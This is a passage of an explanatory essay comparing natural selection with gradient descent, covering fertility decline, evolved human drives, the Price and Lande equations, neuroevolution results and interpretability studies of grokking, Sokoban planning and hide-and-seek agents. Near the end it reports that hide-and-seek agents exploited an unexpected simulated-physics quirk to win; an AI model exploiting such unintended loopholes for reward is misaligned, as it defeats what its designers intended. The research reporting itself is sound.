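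The United Nations attributes the decline partly to the rising cost of children as economies move away from farming and parents invest more in schooling, nutrition and healthcare, and partly to the spread of contraception and new ideas about family size. Small families could still be good for fitness, just as a bird may raise more chicks from fewer eggs. Two studies tested this by counting later generations. Hillard Kaplan and colleagues reported in 1995 on more than 7,000 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, and found that the men with the most children also had the most grandchildren. In 2012, Anna Goodman and colleagues traced the descendants of about 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929. People who had fewer children also had fewer descendants, although those descendants were richer and better educated.

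The wish to give each child a good start therefore seems to reduce the number of descendants people have in rich countries today. But both studies cover a few generations without a famine. If a future disaster killed mainly the poor, small wealthy families might end up with more descendants, since one very bad generation can cancel the gains of several good ones.

Status competition can raise the cost of children further. If one family pays for private tutoring, its neighbours have to pay too or their children fall behind. Using an economic model of South Korea, Seongeun Kim, Michèle Tertilt and Minchul Yum estimated in 2024 that fertility there would be 28 percent higher if parents did not compare their children's education with other children's. The estimate depends on how accurate the model is. Status probably helped our ancestors to find mates and feed their children, but the model shows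 a specific way that a drive for status could now lower fertility.

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick doubt that any of the usual explanations fully accounts for falling fertility. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), the recent fall has been concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women, whereas long education and demanding careers should have affected richer, more educated women more. In 2025 the fertility rate was 0.87 children per woman in Thailand and 1.01 in Colombia, neither of which is among the richest countries. The two economists conjecture that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. Because children come in whole numbers, a few changed decisions can lower the average substantially. Suppose 100 women would have averaged 2.1 children. If ten of them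 stop at two instead of three, and another ten have none instead of two, the average falls to 1.8. Qazinform notes that the economists present this explanation as speculative.

Some of the decline in fertility has occurred even though people still want children. The United Nations reports that people in low-fertility countries tend to have fewer children than they want and remain childless more often than they intended. They also start later. In 1994, the average age of mothers at birth was below 30 in every country with fertility below 2.1 births per woman, but by 2024 it was above 30 in two-thirds of such countries. People who want children but put more immediate aims first, such as finding a partner, a secure job or a home, may find that they can no longer conceive.

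### Present behaviour and past design

Researchers who apply evolution to human behaviour disagree about how much these counts of descendants can explain. Behavioural ecologists test whether people's behaviour raises their fitness under present conditions. One of them, Austin Hughes, wrote in 1987 that explaining present behaviour by past advantages is a weak method. Researchers can count children today but cannot observe the past. Robin Dunbar suggested in 1988 that social systems could vary within a species because individuals follow one rule, such as rearing as many offspring as possible to maturity, in different circumstances.

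Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, argue that this confuses the process of evolution with the psychology it produced. Present behaviour raises fitness, except by coincidence, only to the extent that the present resembles the past in ways that matter to people's inherited mechanisms. Symons compares Dunbar's rule to a chess program that contains only the instruction to win. He thinks researchers should look for design instead, by comparing species and examining how precisely and economically a mechanism performs its function.

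Symons also argues that a correlation with reproduction is poor evidence about design. Even if fever helps the body fight infection, the people with the highest fevers may have the fewest children, because they were the sickest to begin with. People who step out of the way of trucks probably have more children than people who don't, but counting those children wouldn't show how the brain detects an approaching object. Symons applies this argument to Napoleon Chagnon's well-known study of the Yanomamö, a people of the Amazon rainforest, which found that men who had killed had more children than other men of the same age. He replies that many different motives could produce this result, so it doesn't test any hypothesis about the mind.

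The two approaches make different predictions about wealth. If people behave in ways that maximise their fitness, the rich should use their money to have more children, or at least more grandchildren. If people instead have inherited drives that suited past conditions, they should still seek wealth, status and sex, but whether this leads to children will depend on where they live.

In societies without modern contraception, wealth often leads to more children. Monique Borgerhoff Mulder found in the 1980s that richer men among the Kipsigis, farmers and herders in Kenya, had more wives and more surviving children. In industrial countries, better-educated women have usually had fewer children, but men with higher incomes often have more, largely because poor men are more likely to remain childless. Studies of grandchildren in Albuquerque and later descendants in Sweden count against the idea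 that having fewer children eventually produces more descendants.

These data fit inherited drives better than a general tendency to maximise fitness, but they came from counting children, a method Symons considers ineffective. The search for past design also has a weakness, because it can accommodate a positive correlation between wealth and number of children in one country and a negative one in another, unless researchers specify in advance which conditions should make the difference. Pérusse's study comes close to specifying this by separating the sexual behaviour that status should still produce from the births that contraception prevents. Tooby and Cosmides accept correlations as a possible starting point but say they need a causal explanation.

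### Eight billion people

Judged by population size, a cruder measure, human drives have served reproduction very well. The United Nations (2024) counts 8.2 billion people and expects about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI, argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that numbers like these make human evolution a success, and he disagrees with people who cite it as a warning about AI. He says that if a typical great ape species scores 1, humans score more than 10,000. There are at most about 300,000 wild chimpanzees, so humans outnumber them by more than 27,000 to one.

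Cannell adds that if intelligence commonly made animals stop reproducing, archaeologists should have found the ruins of other intelligent species that died out. This part of his argument is weak because humans are the only species known to have developed advanced technology, so the absence of ruins may mean only that such species hardly ever evolve.

The main reply from his readers is that selection favours genes that become more common relative to others in the same population, not large populations as such. One commenter, TekhneMakre, imagines a gene that makes every member of a species reproduce slightly less, but whose carriers still reproduce slightly more than the rest. Because the harm falls equally on carriers and non-carriers, it doesn't affect their relative fitness. The gene spreads to the whole population, even if the species then dies out.

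Another commenter objects that, by this standard, a gene would be a perfect success if it reduced a population from a million to ten and all ten survivors carried it. Cannell replies to TekhneMakre that selection also acts on larger groups, which can hold back genes that harm the whole species. But the objection about the shrinking population assumes that selection has to avoid outcomes people would call failures, which the usual theory doesn't require. A population can also grow while many of its members pass up chances to have more children than their neighbours.

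Fitness is measured relative to others, so if everyone had half as many children, every gene could remain as common as before. The worldwide fall in fertility therefore does not by itself show that human drives fail to serve reproduction. Better evidence that people do not pursue fitness comes from individuals who could easily have more children than others but choose not to, often knowing that they will leave fewer descendants.

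Cannell's argument is stronger when he points out that many people do want descendants, citing old noble families' concern with their bloodlines. Couples have also had more than ten million children by in vitro fertilisation, even though the treatment is expensive and often unpleasant. People also still favour kin. In an experiment that Elainie Madsen and colleagues reported in 2007, people held a painful posture to earn money or goods for a relative, and generally held it longer for closer relatives.

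### Judging the drives separately

In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, the blogger dynomight takes a list of human motives from the psychologist Douglas Kenrick and his colleagues and scores how strongly modern people still pursue each one, where 10 means as strongly as their ancestors did. Status gets 10, physical needs 9.5, parenting 7 and friendship 6, and the average is 8.2. Dynomight says the numbers are made up, and nobody has a measure of ancestral motives to check them against. They do illustrate that most drives could still be strong even though together they no longer lead to many children, a possibility that can't be seen from total fertility alone.

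Dynomight thinks two opposite conclusions are defensible. One is that human drives have failed, because they don't lead most men to take the best opportunity they now have to reproduce. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would give up most of his ordinary life to donate sperm. One Dutch donor did this and may have about 1,000 biological children. Most men have no interest in donating, because sperm donation did not exist when their drives evolved.

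The other conclusion is that human drives still serve reproduction well. People plan to have children, freeze their eggs and adopt, even though birth control could have ended reproduction almost entirely. One reader of the essay adds that people readily accept sweeteners without calories but would be horrified by the idea of raising a fake child. Some birds, by comparison, will neglect their own eggs to sit on an enormous artificial one.

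Sperm donation is strong evidence that people lack a general desire for descendants, but we can learn little from it about whether they want to raise children of their own. Evidently they do, but only to a limited extent. Dynomight also points out that this desire may not be entirely biological. Many people learn from their parents and neighbours that they ought to have a family, and birth rates might be lower still if they did not.

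### Will selection raise fertility again?

If some people inherit a stronger wish for children, they should leave more descendants who share it. Cannell argues that this is a final safeguard, because if other drives failed too often, the genes of people who consciously want many descendants would spread.

The number of children people have is partly inherited, so selection can act on it. Felix Tropf and colleagues estimated in 2015 that common genetic differences explain about 10 percent of the variation in the number of children among British and Dutch women. The genes involved probably influence motives more than the physical ability to conceive. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* notes that researchers have found no inheritance of that ability, even in populations without contraception. Parents also pass on values that affect childbearing. *Fertility in Advanced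 Societies* describes research in which the children's religiosity fully accounted for the similarity between their childbearing and their parents'.

Geneticists have measured selection directly. Augustine Kong and colleagues reported in 2017 that gene variants associated with longer education had become slightly rarer among Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, because carriers had fewer children. The change was about a hundredth of a standard deviation per decade. Icelanders' average time in education rose greatly over the same period, so social changes far outweighed the effect of selection.

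Family size responds slowly too. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* finds that each additional sibling is associated with about 4 percent higher fertility, whatever the cause. Suppose that of ten women, three have no children, two have one, three have two, one has three and one has four. They average 1.5 children. But large families contribute more children to the next generation, so the average child comes from a family with 2.6 children. If people from a family of average size have 1.5 children, the extra 1.1 siblings would raise the next generation's average to about 1.57. At that rate, the average would take about eight generations, or well over 200 years, to return to 2.1 if nothing else changed.

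*The cultural evolution of fertility decline* describes models by Kolk and colleagues in which people inherit preferences about family size from their parents but can also copy a preference for small families from others. In these models, when children closely resemble their parents, preferences for large families eventually take over. Low fertility lasts only if new ways of life that favour small families keep appearing frequently.

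Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues argue in *Heritable fertility is not sufficient for positive long-term population growth* that inheritance need not eventually bring growth back. One reason is that some children leave their parents' community or have smaller families. If women in a religious community average three children, the community can replace itself from its own children only if at least 70 percent of them stay and have families just as large. The norm of three children may not last either. Geruso and Spears, quoted in *Sex, Drugs and Economics* (2026), write that fertility is low or falling in religious populations as well as secular ones.

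## Gradient descent and natural selection compared

Family size responds slowly to selection because children resemble their parents only slightly in this trait. In general, a trait's average changes quickly if the trait strongly affects reproduction and animals differ in it for inherited reasons. Biologists express this in equations that look much like the gradient descent formula, so we can say fairly exactly where the two processes are alike.

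### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price, a chemist who had turned to evolutionary theory, published an equation for how the average of a trait changes between generations. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes its general form as

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here *z* is the trait, such as leg length in wolves, and z̄ is its average. A parent's relative fitness *w* is its share of the offspring divided by its share of the parents. Cov(*w*, *z*), the covariance of fitness and the trait, is the effect of selection. It is positive if parents with more of the trait leave more offspring. Δ*z* is the difference in the trait between a parent and its offspring. E(*w* Δ*z*), the average of that difference weighted by fitness, covers whatever else happens between generations, such as mutation.

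Suppose half the wolves in a population have legs 70 centimetres long and a relative fitness of 0.95, while the other half have legs of 74 centimetres and a fitness of 1.05. The covariance between fitness and leg length is 0.1, so selection alone would raise the average from 72 to 72.1 centimetres. If a poor summer gives every litter legs 0.03 centimetres shorter than their parents', the second term is −0.03 and the average rises by 0.07 centimetres.

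The covariance also equals the slope of fitness against the trait, multiplied by the variance of the trait. In the example, fitness rises by 0.025 per centimetre and the variance is 4, so the covariance is again 0.1. If either the slope or the variance is zero, selection has no effect on the average.

The equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so it is true of any two generations, but nobody can use it to predict anything until the fitnesses are supplied. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer's remark that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other team. Gardner replies that a child learning football needs to be told exactly that, and that the equation is useful because it defines selection in general. That is a fair defence, but nobody can predict from a definition alone how long the wolves' legs will be in ten generations.

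### Lande's equation and the gradient step

Predictions require assumptions about inheritance. In the 1970s the biologist Russell Lande worked out the case of several traits at once:

Δz̄ = G ∇ln W̄

Now z̄ is a list of trait averages and W̄ is the mean fitness of the population. The selection gradient, ∇ln W̄, lists how much the logarithm of mean fitness would rise per unit increase in each average. The matrix *G* contains the inherited variance of every trait and the inherited covariance of every pair. This form of the equation holds when inherited values follow a bell curve, offspring match their parents on average, and an animal's fitness doesn't depend on how common its type is.

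If the loss is minus ln W̄, a gradient descent step is

Δθ = −η ∇L = η ∇ln W̄

The only difference is that a single number, the learning rate η, replaces the matrix *G*.

Suppose leg length and paw size each have a variance of 1, and a covariance of 0.5 because some genes enlarge both. Longer legs help and paw size makes no difference, so the selection gradient is (0.2, 0). Lande's equation gives

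legs: 1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.2

paws: 0.5 × 0.2 + 1 × 0 = 0.1

The paws grow although nothing selects for larger paws. A plain gradient step changes only the legs.

| Selection gradient (legs, paws) | Change by Lande's equation | Plain gradient step, η = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0) | (0.2, 0.1) | (0.2, 0) |
| (0.2, −0.05) | (0.175, 0.05) | (0.2, −0.05) |

In the second row, paws grow larger even though larger paws are a slight handicap. The brain expands similarly in González-Forero's model, through its correlation with egg follicles.

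The table compares traits with parameters, but a parameter is more like a gene. *Geometric framework for biological evolution* (2026) matches the genetic variables that evolution adjusts with a network's parameters, which are its weights and biases. The counterpart of a trait is something the network does, and one parameter can affect several outputs. Suppose a network's first output equals θ₁ and its second equals 0.5θ₁ + 0.87θ₂. If only the first output affects the loss, a step that raises θ₁ by 0.2 also raises the second output by 0.1, just as the wolves' paws grew with their legs. Training can therefore change behaviour that has no effect on the loss, if that behaviour shares parameters with behaviour that does.

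### One formula for many algorithms

Starting from the Price equation, Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law*, derives a form that covers natural selection and most learning algorithms:

Δθ = M f + b + ξ

The force *f* is usually the slope of performance with respect to each parameter. The metric *M* sets how far a given slope moves the parameters. The bias *b* covers other systematic changes, such as momentum, which carries a parameter further in the direction it was already moving. The noise ξ averages to zero.

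| Process | Metric M | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Variances and covariances of traits | The variants that the population happens to contain |
| Gradient descent | The same number, η, for every parameter | The engineer |
| Newton's method | The inverse of the curvature | The second derivatives at the current point |
| Adam, a popular refinement of gradient descent | A separate scale for each parameter | Gradients from earlier steps |

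Newton's method is an example of how a metric can change the distance each parameter moves. Suppose two parameters both have a slope of 1, but the slope changes by 10 per unit for the first and by 0.1 per unit for the second. Newton's method moves the first by 0.1 and the second by 10. Gradient descent would move both by the same amount, which is too far for the first or too little for the second.

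The effect of natural selection on a trait depends on the trait's variance, which selection itself tends to reduce. The best variants displace the rest, so variance falls in the direction of strongest selection. If the variance in leg length drops from 1 to 0.25, a selection gradient of 0.2 lengthens the legs by 0.05 instead of 0.2. Mutation can restore the variance, but this may take a long time. In gradient descent, an engineer can set the learning rate to whatever training needs.

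Frank calls the law "simply a notational partition of change" and says it is not an empirical hypothesis. It therefore doesn't show that selection and training produce similar systems or work equally fast. Very different things can follow the same formula, as a savings account and a colony of bacteria can when they grow. In *Direct From Darwin*, Grimmer (2026) objects that the law can be used to label the parts of an algorithm but not to identify an evolutionary process that would behave like it. He also criticises the noise term, which Frank adds to complete the law without deriving it from genetic drift.

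### When random mutation follows the gradient

In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) ran a more demanding test, checking whether random mutation of a single network could reproduce gradient descent. Their procedure adds a small random number, with standard deviation σ, to every parameter. It keeps the change if the loss *U* falls. If the loss rises by Δ*U*, it keeps the change with probability e^(−βΔU), so a higher β means stricter selection. It then repeats these steps.

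For small enough mutations, the average change per trial is

−(βσ²/2) ∇U

This is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, plus random noise. If β is 1,000 and σ is 0.001, the learning rate is 0.0005. A tiny random change is about as likely to lower the loss as to raise it, so rejecting some of the changes that raise it leaves a slight average movement downhill. Sideways movements cancel out over many trials. Under the strictest rule, which rejects every change that raises the loss, the average movement still points straight downhill, but its length is about 0.4σ however steep the slope is.

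The researchers checked this on networks that learned to reproduce a sine curve, including one with 90 parameters and another with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters. The average of 1,000 mutation runs for the small network, and of 100 for the large one, closely matched gradient descent for each parameter. Individual runs strayed from the average, and in a third network, with β at 1,000, they looked little like gradient descent. With larger mutations, networks can still learn, up to a point, but they no longer follow the gradient.

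This procedure has no population and no offspring, and its acceptance rule comes from physics. A later paper, *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, 2023), starts closer to biology. It uses a model from population genetics in which selection is strong and mutations are so rare that each one succeeds or fails independently of the others. The paper's algorithm tries many random changes of limited size, tests each separately and keeps the best. As the number of trials grows without limit, the result approaches a step of stochastic gradient descent, which is gradient descent on a random batch of the training data. The proof requires very small steps and a smooth loss surface that isn't flat. The biological model describes organisms that were well adapted until their environment changed, so it fits a network best near the end of training or when engineers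 adapt a good network to a new task.

Grimmer derives a wider range of algorithms from a large asexual population with blind mutation. He divides the population into lineages and follows the average genotype of each. Mutation adds a fixed amount of variance every generation, and any variance that a lineage doesn't retain among its own members has to appear as random drift of the lineage as a whole. To a good approximation,

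drift variance = mutation variance − growth in the lineage's own variance

If mutation adds 0.010 of variance and the variance within the lineage grows by 0.004, the drift has the remaining variance of 0.006. The division into lineages is only a way of accounting for variance, so a researcher can choose how much each lineage keeps. Some choices reproduce stochastic gradient descent, and others approximations of Newton's method. Adam fits only after Grimmer alters its momentum term.

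Together these results strongly suggest that selection and gradient descent are related kinds of search. Blind changes can follow a slope without anything calculating it. But the proofs cover much simpler conditions than those in which human brains evolved. Grimmer assumes asexual reproduction and a fitness that doesn't depend on which other types are common. Human ancestors reproduced sexually, and their success in a contest depended on how capable their rivals were.

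### Blind mutations and computed gradients

Arthur argues that stochastic gradient descent is a form of cumulative selection because it meets his three conditions: a system varies, some of its states persist longer than others, and each state persists about as well as the ones just before it. Each update changes the parameters, partly at random because the training data is chosen randomly. Parameters change quickly when they are far from their best values, where the slopes are steep, and slowly when they are near them. A small learning rate keeps successive states similar.

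The gradient directs these changes, however, whereas mutations occur without regard to whether they will help. Arthur answers this objection by comparing gradient descent to selective breeding, in which people control the variation among offspring. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a breeder decides which dogs mate but can't decide which new mutations the puppies carry. His second condition is also doubtful in some cases, because a network on a flat part of the loss surface changes slowly even if its loss is high. Gradient descent does build on earlier improvements, which makes cumulative search fast, but it doesn't generate variants and then select among them.

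The advantage of a computed direction grows with the number of parameters. Kucharavy and colleagues give a formula for the chance that a random change points within a certain angle of the gradient. For an angle of 45 degrees, it works out as follows:

| Number of parameters | Chance of a direction within 45 degrees |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 4 |
| 10 | About 1 in 134 |
| 100 | About 1 in 14 quadrillion |

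Blind search still makes progress, since nearly half of all tiny changes lower the loss a little, but it is very slow. In a network with 7,489 parameters, a typical mutation moves the parameters a total distance of about 87σ, yet under the strictest acceptance rule the search moves downhill by an average of only 0.4σ per trial.

Unlike mutation, gradient descent requires a loss that changes smoothly with the parameters, so it can't directly train a network with parts that make all-or-nothing choices. It also normally adjusts a fixed list of parameters, whereas a mutation can duplicate a gene, creating a spare copy that later mutations can modify.

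### Information per update

A rule that only keeps or rejects a mutation yields at most one bit per trial. A gradient contains a separate number for each parameter. Finding the gradient of the 7,489-parameter network by changing one parameter at a time would take 7,490 loss calculations. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, finds all the numbers together with roughly as much computation as a few loss calculations.

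A population carries out many trials at once, so the limit that Hledík and colleagues derived grows with population size. But each animal either reproduces or doesn't, so selection acts on all its genes together. An animal with one helpful mutation and one slightly harmful one may pass on both, though sexual reproduction can separate them in later generations. Gradient descent can strengthen a useful connection and weaken a harmful one in the same step.

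These counts exaggerate how much more a training step can add. A batch of ten examples contains limited information about the task, and calculating a million slopes from it doesn't create any more.

### A population and a single model

Ordinary training changes one model, while selection changes the mix of variants in a population. The mean fitness in Lande's equation is an average over these variants, so small bumps and dips in the fitness landscape partly cancel out. Gradient descent, by contrast, uses the slope at one point. Frank notes that some algorithms get part of the benefit of a population in other ways, for example by averaging gradients over a batch of data or, in Adam, over recent steps.

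Grimmer uses a maze to illustrate what a population can do. Every point in the corridors has the same fitness, the walls are fatal, and a single exit leads to higher fitness. A population that starts in a remote corner spreads along the corridors by mutation until some of its members reach the exit. Plain gradient descent would never move from the same corner, because the slope there is zero.

Members of a population also compete, so an animal's relative fitness falls when its rivals improve. In ordinary training on fixed data, a model's loss doesn't depend on how well any other model performs. Engineers can make agents compete during training, and each agent's success then depends on how well its rivals perform, as it does in nature.

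### A genome that builds a learner

The equations describe how a list of numbers changes, but not what the numbers do. Natural selection changes DNA, which directs the growth of a brain that then learns for years. When an animal dies, whatever it learned is lost unless others have copied it. In ordinary training, gradient descent directly changes the weights of the AI system itself. These weights store what the system has learned about grammar or arithmetic, and engineers can copy them exactly.

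Weights therefore resemble a genome in that the outer search changes them, but they also hold learned knowledge and produce behaviour directly, as a brain's synapses do. A network's weights do not have to be compressed into something as small as a genome unless researchers add that constraint, as Shuvaev and colleagues did.

Some training methods come closer to evolution. MAML++ trains a network's starting weights so that the network can learn new tasks quickly. Grimmer treats its training objective as a model of childhood, in which each failure at a task brings a small risk of death. Language models can also adapt to examples in a prompt without changing their weights. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, argues that this is not really learning, because it doesn't permanently change the model. But it resembles an animal's learning in that training, like evolution,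 produces a general ability to adapt, which the model then uses on details that were not in its training.

### A changing environment and a chosen dataset

No one chooses the conditions in which animals evolve. R. A. Fisher, a founder of population genetics, thought that constant deterioration of the environment was a major cause of adaptation. Grimmer allows for such change by letting the fitness function vary between generations, as it would if successive generations of birds hatched in a desert, a swamp and a city. The selection gradient can also reverse. If leg length has a variance of 1, a gradient of 0.2 in one generation and −0.2 in the next leaves the average leg length where it started.

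Engineers usually choose a dataset in advance and shuffle it so that each part of training contains a similar mixture. This matters because a network tends to lose an old skill when it trains only on a new task. Erden explains that the new loss doesn't measure performance on the old task, so nothing stops gradient descent from changing the weights that the old skill needed. Engineers can prevent this by mixing in old examples, although this takes more resources as the system learns more. Selection doesn't protect unused abilities either, as the blind cave fish show, but animals usually lose them over many generations, whereas gradient descent can destroy a skill within one training run.

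The contrast is weaker in reinforcement learning, where an agent's own actions partly determine which situations it learns from. Even then, engineers can pause training, test the agent in new situations, change its environment or return to an earlier version. Natural selection has no stored copies of variants that have died out.

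## Complex mechanisms found in networks trained on simple objectives

Nobody can examine the brains of human ancestors, but researchers can examine every number in a network's saved copies. The field of interpretability tries to work out from these numbers how a network produces its answers. In a few cases, researchers have found complex mechanisms that training on a simple objective produced, and have worked out what they do.

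### Predicting the next word

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In the first and longest stage of training, the loss is

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here *x_t* is the token at position *t*, and *p* is the probability the model gave it based only on the tokens before it. The sum runs over all *T* tokens in a batch of text. A probability of 0.9 for the right token adds 0.11 to the sum, and a probability of 0.3 adds 1.20.

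Suppose a sentence begins "The keys to the old cabinet" and the next word is "are". A model that has learned only that "is" and "are" often follow nouns might give "are" a probability of 0.3. A model that can pick out the subject of the sentence might give it 0.9, which lowers the loss on that word by about 1.10. If one word in 200 depends on this skill, the average loss falls by only 0.0055, but gradient descent can learn from an improvement this small if it is consistent across many texts.

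| Text so far | Next word | What makes the word easier to predict |
|---|---|---|
| The keys to the old cabinet | are | The verb agrees with "keys", not "cabinet" |
| The capital of the state containing Dallas is | Austin | Dallas is in Texas, and Austin is the capital of Texas |
| The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is | 8 | The animal is a spider, and spiders have eight legs |

The average loss is lowest when the probability the model gives each continuation matches how often people write it in that context. Learning anything that influences what people write therefore helps with prediction, including grammar, geography and what a character in a story knows. Memorising helps only with passages that recur. Most sentences in varied text are new, so learning a rule that covers many of them lowers the loss more than memorising any one sentence.

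But a high probability for the correct word lowers the loss by the same amount however the model computes it. A mechanism that infers "spider" would do as well on the last sentence in the table as a stored link between "spins webs" and "8". Researchers can't tell from the loss alone which one training produced.

### A network that adds by rotation

Researchers have come closest to a complete explanation with networks far smaller than a language model. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to add numbers modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours, where 0 follows 112, so 70 + 60 gives 130 − 113 = 17. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 5 comes after 4. It trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible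 pairs.

The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on pairs it hadn't been trained on, as if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network had come to treat numbers as positions on a circle and to add them by rotation. At frequency *k*, the number *a* becomes an angle of 360° × *k* × *a* / 113, which the network represents by its sine and cosine. With *k* = 14, and leaving out full turns, 70 becomes 242.1° and 60 becomes 156.1°. The middle of the network combines the two angles using an identity from trigonometry:

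cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

(−0.468 × −0.914) − (−0.884 × 0.405) = 0.786

This is the cosine of 38.2°, the angle for 17. A similar identity gives the sine. The end of the network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and 38.2°, so the right answer scores 1.

One frequency isn't enough, because the angle for 25 is only 3.2° away from the angle for 17. The network therefore uses five frequencies and adds up the scores. It gives them somewhat different weights, but with equal weights the scores would be:

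| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

To test this account, the researchers altered the network's output. Removing any of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss. Removing everything else reduced the loss by 70 percent, so the rest had only been adding noise. In the middle layer, 433 of the 512 neurons responded mostly to a single frequency.

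Copies of the network saved during training showed that it memorised the training pairs in its first 1,400 passes. The rotation mechanism formed gradually over the next 8,000, while accuracy on new pairs barely changed. That accuracy jumped when the network lost what it had memorised. As with the hardest logic function in Lenski and colleagues' experiment, most of the mechanism was in place before the behaviour appeared.

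Rotation and memorising both give the right answers on the training pairs, so the loss on those pairs did not favour either. But training also included weight decay, a common addition that shrinks every parameter a little at each step. Rotation needs smaller parameters than a long list of answers, so weight decay gradually replaced the memorised answers with rotation. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the networks did not grok. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise describes grokking as a competition between a generalising mechanism and a memorising one.

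Later studies have found related but different mechanisms in other networks. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) examined whether networks learn similar algorithms for other mathematical operations, such as combining permutations. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that changing the training settings can change the mechanism, and that simple networks without a transformer's attention layers use many more frequencies. It proposes a more abstract algorithm that covers these variants. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in a network that adds numbers presented as images.

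Using a new mathematical tool, *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a network trained on multiplication converts it into addition by using logarithms. Modulo 7, for example, 2 equals 3² and 6 equals 3³, so one can multiply 2 by 6 by adding the exponents. The result, 3⁵, equals 5 modulo 7, as does 12. Earlier analyses found that networks used every frequency at once, which made multiplication seem to need a messier method. The paper argues that this was an artefact of using a tool suited to addition. A mechanism that looks disorderly may therefore be simple in terms that researchers have not yet tried.

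### Planning in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze but can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a network to play it very well without giving it a model of the game or a procedure for searching through possible moves. The network also solved more puzzles when it had to stand still for a few steps before its first move, so it may have used the extra steps to plan.

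A network that appears to plan might instead be using a large collection of learned habits. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked for plans inside such a network. To count as planning, the network had to form possible sequences of actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on the results.

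Linear probes are simple formulas for predicting a particular fact from a network's activations, the numbers it computes while running. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would step onto it later and from which side. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it and in which direction. The probes did much better with the agent's activations than with the board alone. Together, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

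These routes also changed as they would during a search. They grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time. When the obvious route was blocked, a longer one replaced it. The readings became more accurate even while the agent stood still and the board stayed the same.

A probe can detect information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also tried to change the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and the agent normally took the short one. To its activations they added patterns that the probes associated with never using the short route and with starting on the long one. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added patterns of similar size from untrained probes.

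| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, untrained probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, untrained probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Results varied widely between sets of untrained probes, but trained probes did better on average in every layer. This is strong evidence that the agent's choices depend on an internal plan. The evidence that it evaluates alternatives is weaker, since it comes mainly from examples in which a better route replaces a poor one.

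The network's design also suits the puzzle. Its activations have the same grid layout as the board, and it repeats its calculations three times before each move. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in another type of network and in a network playing a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they say it is unknown whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment. They cite a 2024 paper in which Erik Jenner and colleagues found that a chess-playing network looks ahead.

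### Hide-and-seek

A Sokoban puzzle stays equally hard as the agent improves, but an opponent can improve too. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. At each step, the hiders gained a point if no seeker could see any of them and lost one otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite reward. The agents could move boxes and ramps and lock them in place. The hiders had some time to prepare before the seekers could move.

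The strategies appeared in this order:

1. The seekers learned to chase the hiders, who learned to run away.
2. The hiders used boxes to build shelters.
3. The seekers pushed ramps against the shelters and climbed in.
4. The hiders moved the ramps out of reach and locked them before the seekers could move.
5. The seekers climbed onto a box from a locked ramp and rode the box to the shelter.
6. The hiders locked the boxes as well.

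The reward stayed the same throughout. Each new strategy made the old response inadequate, as in an evolutionary arms race. The agents rode on the box by exploiting a quirk of the simulated physics that the researchers had not expected them to use.

Baker and colleagues compared competition with rewards for exploration, and report that competition led to skills closer to those that matter to people. But the researchers supplied the boxes, the ramps and the ability to lock them, which limited how far the competition could go. The results also concern behaviour, and an agent can arrive at a clever strategy without planning, because it can learn over millions of games that a certain sequence of moves tends to work.

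In 2021, DeepMind combined competition with variety by training agents on hundreds of thousands of small games with different layouts and goals. The agents could then play some games they had not trained on, including versions of hide-and-seek.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

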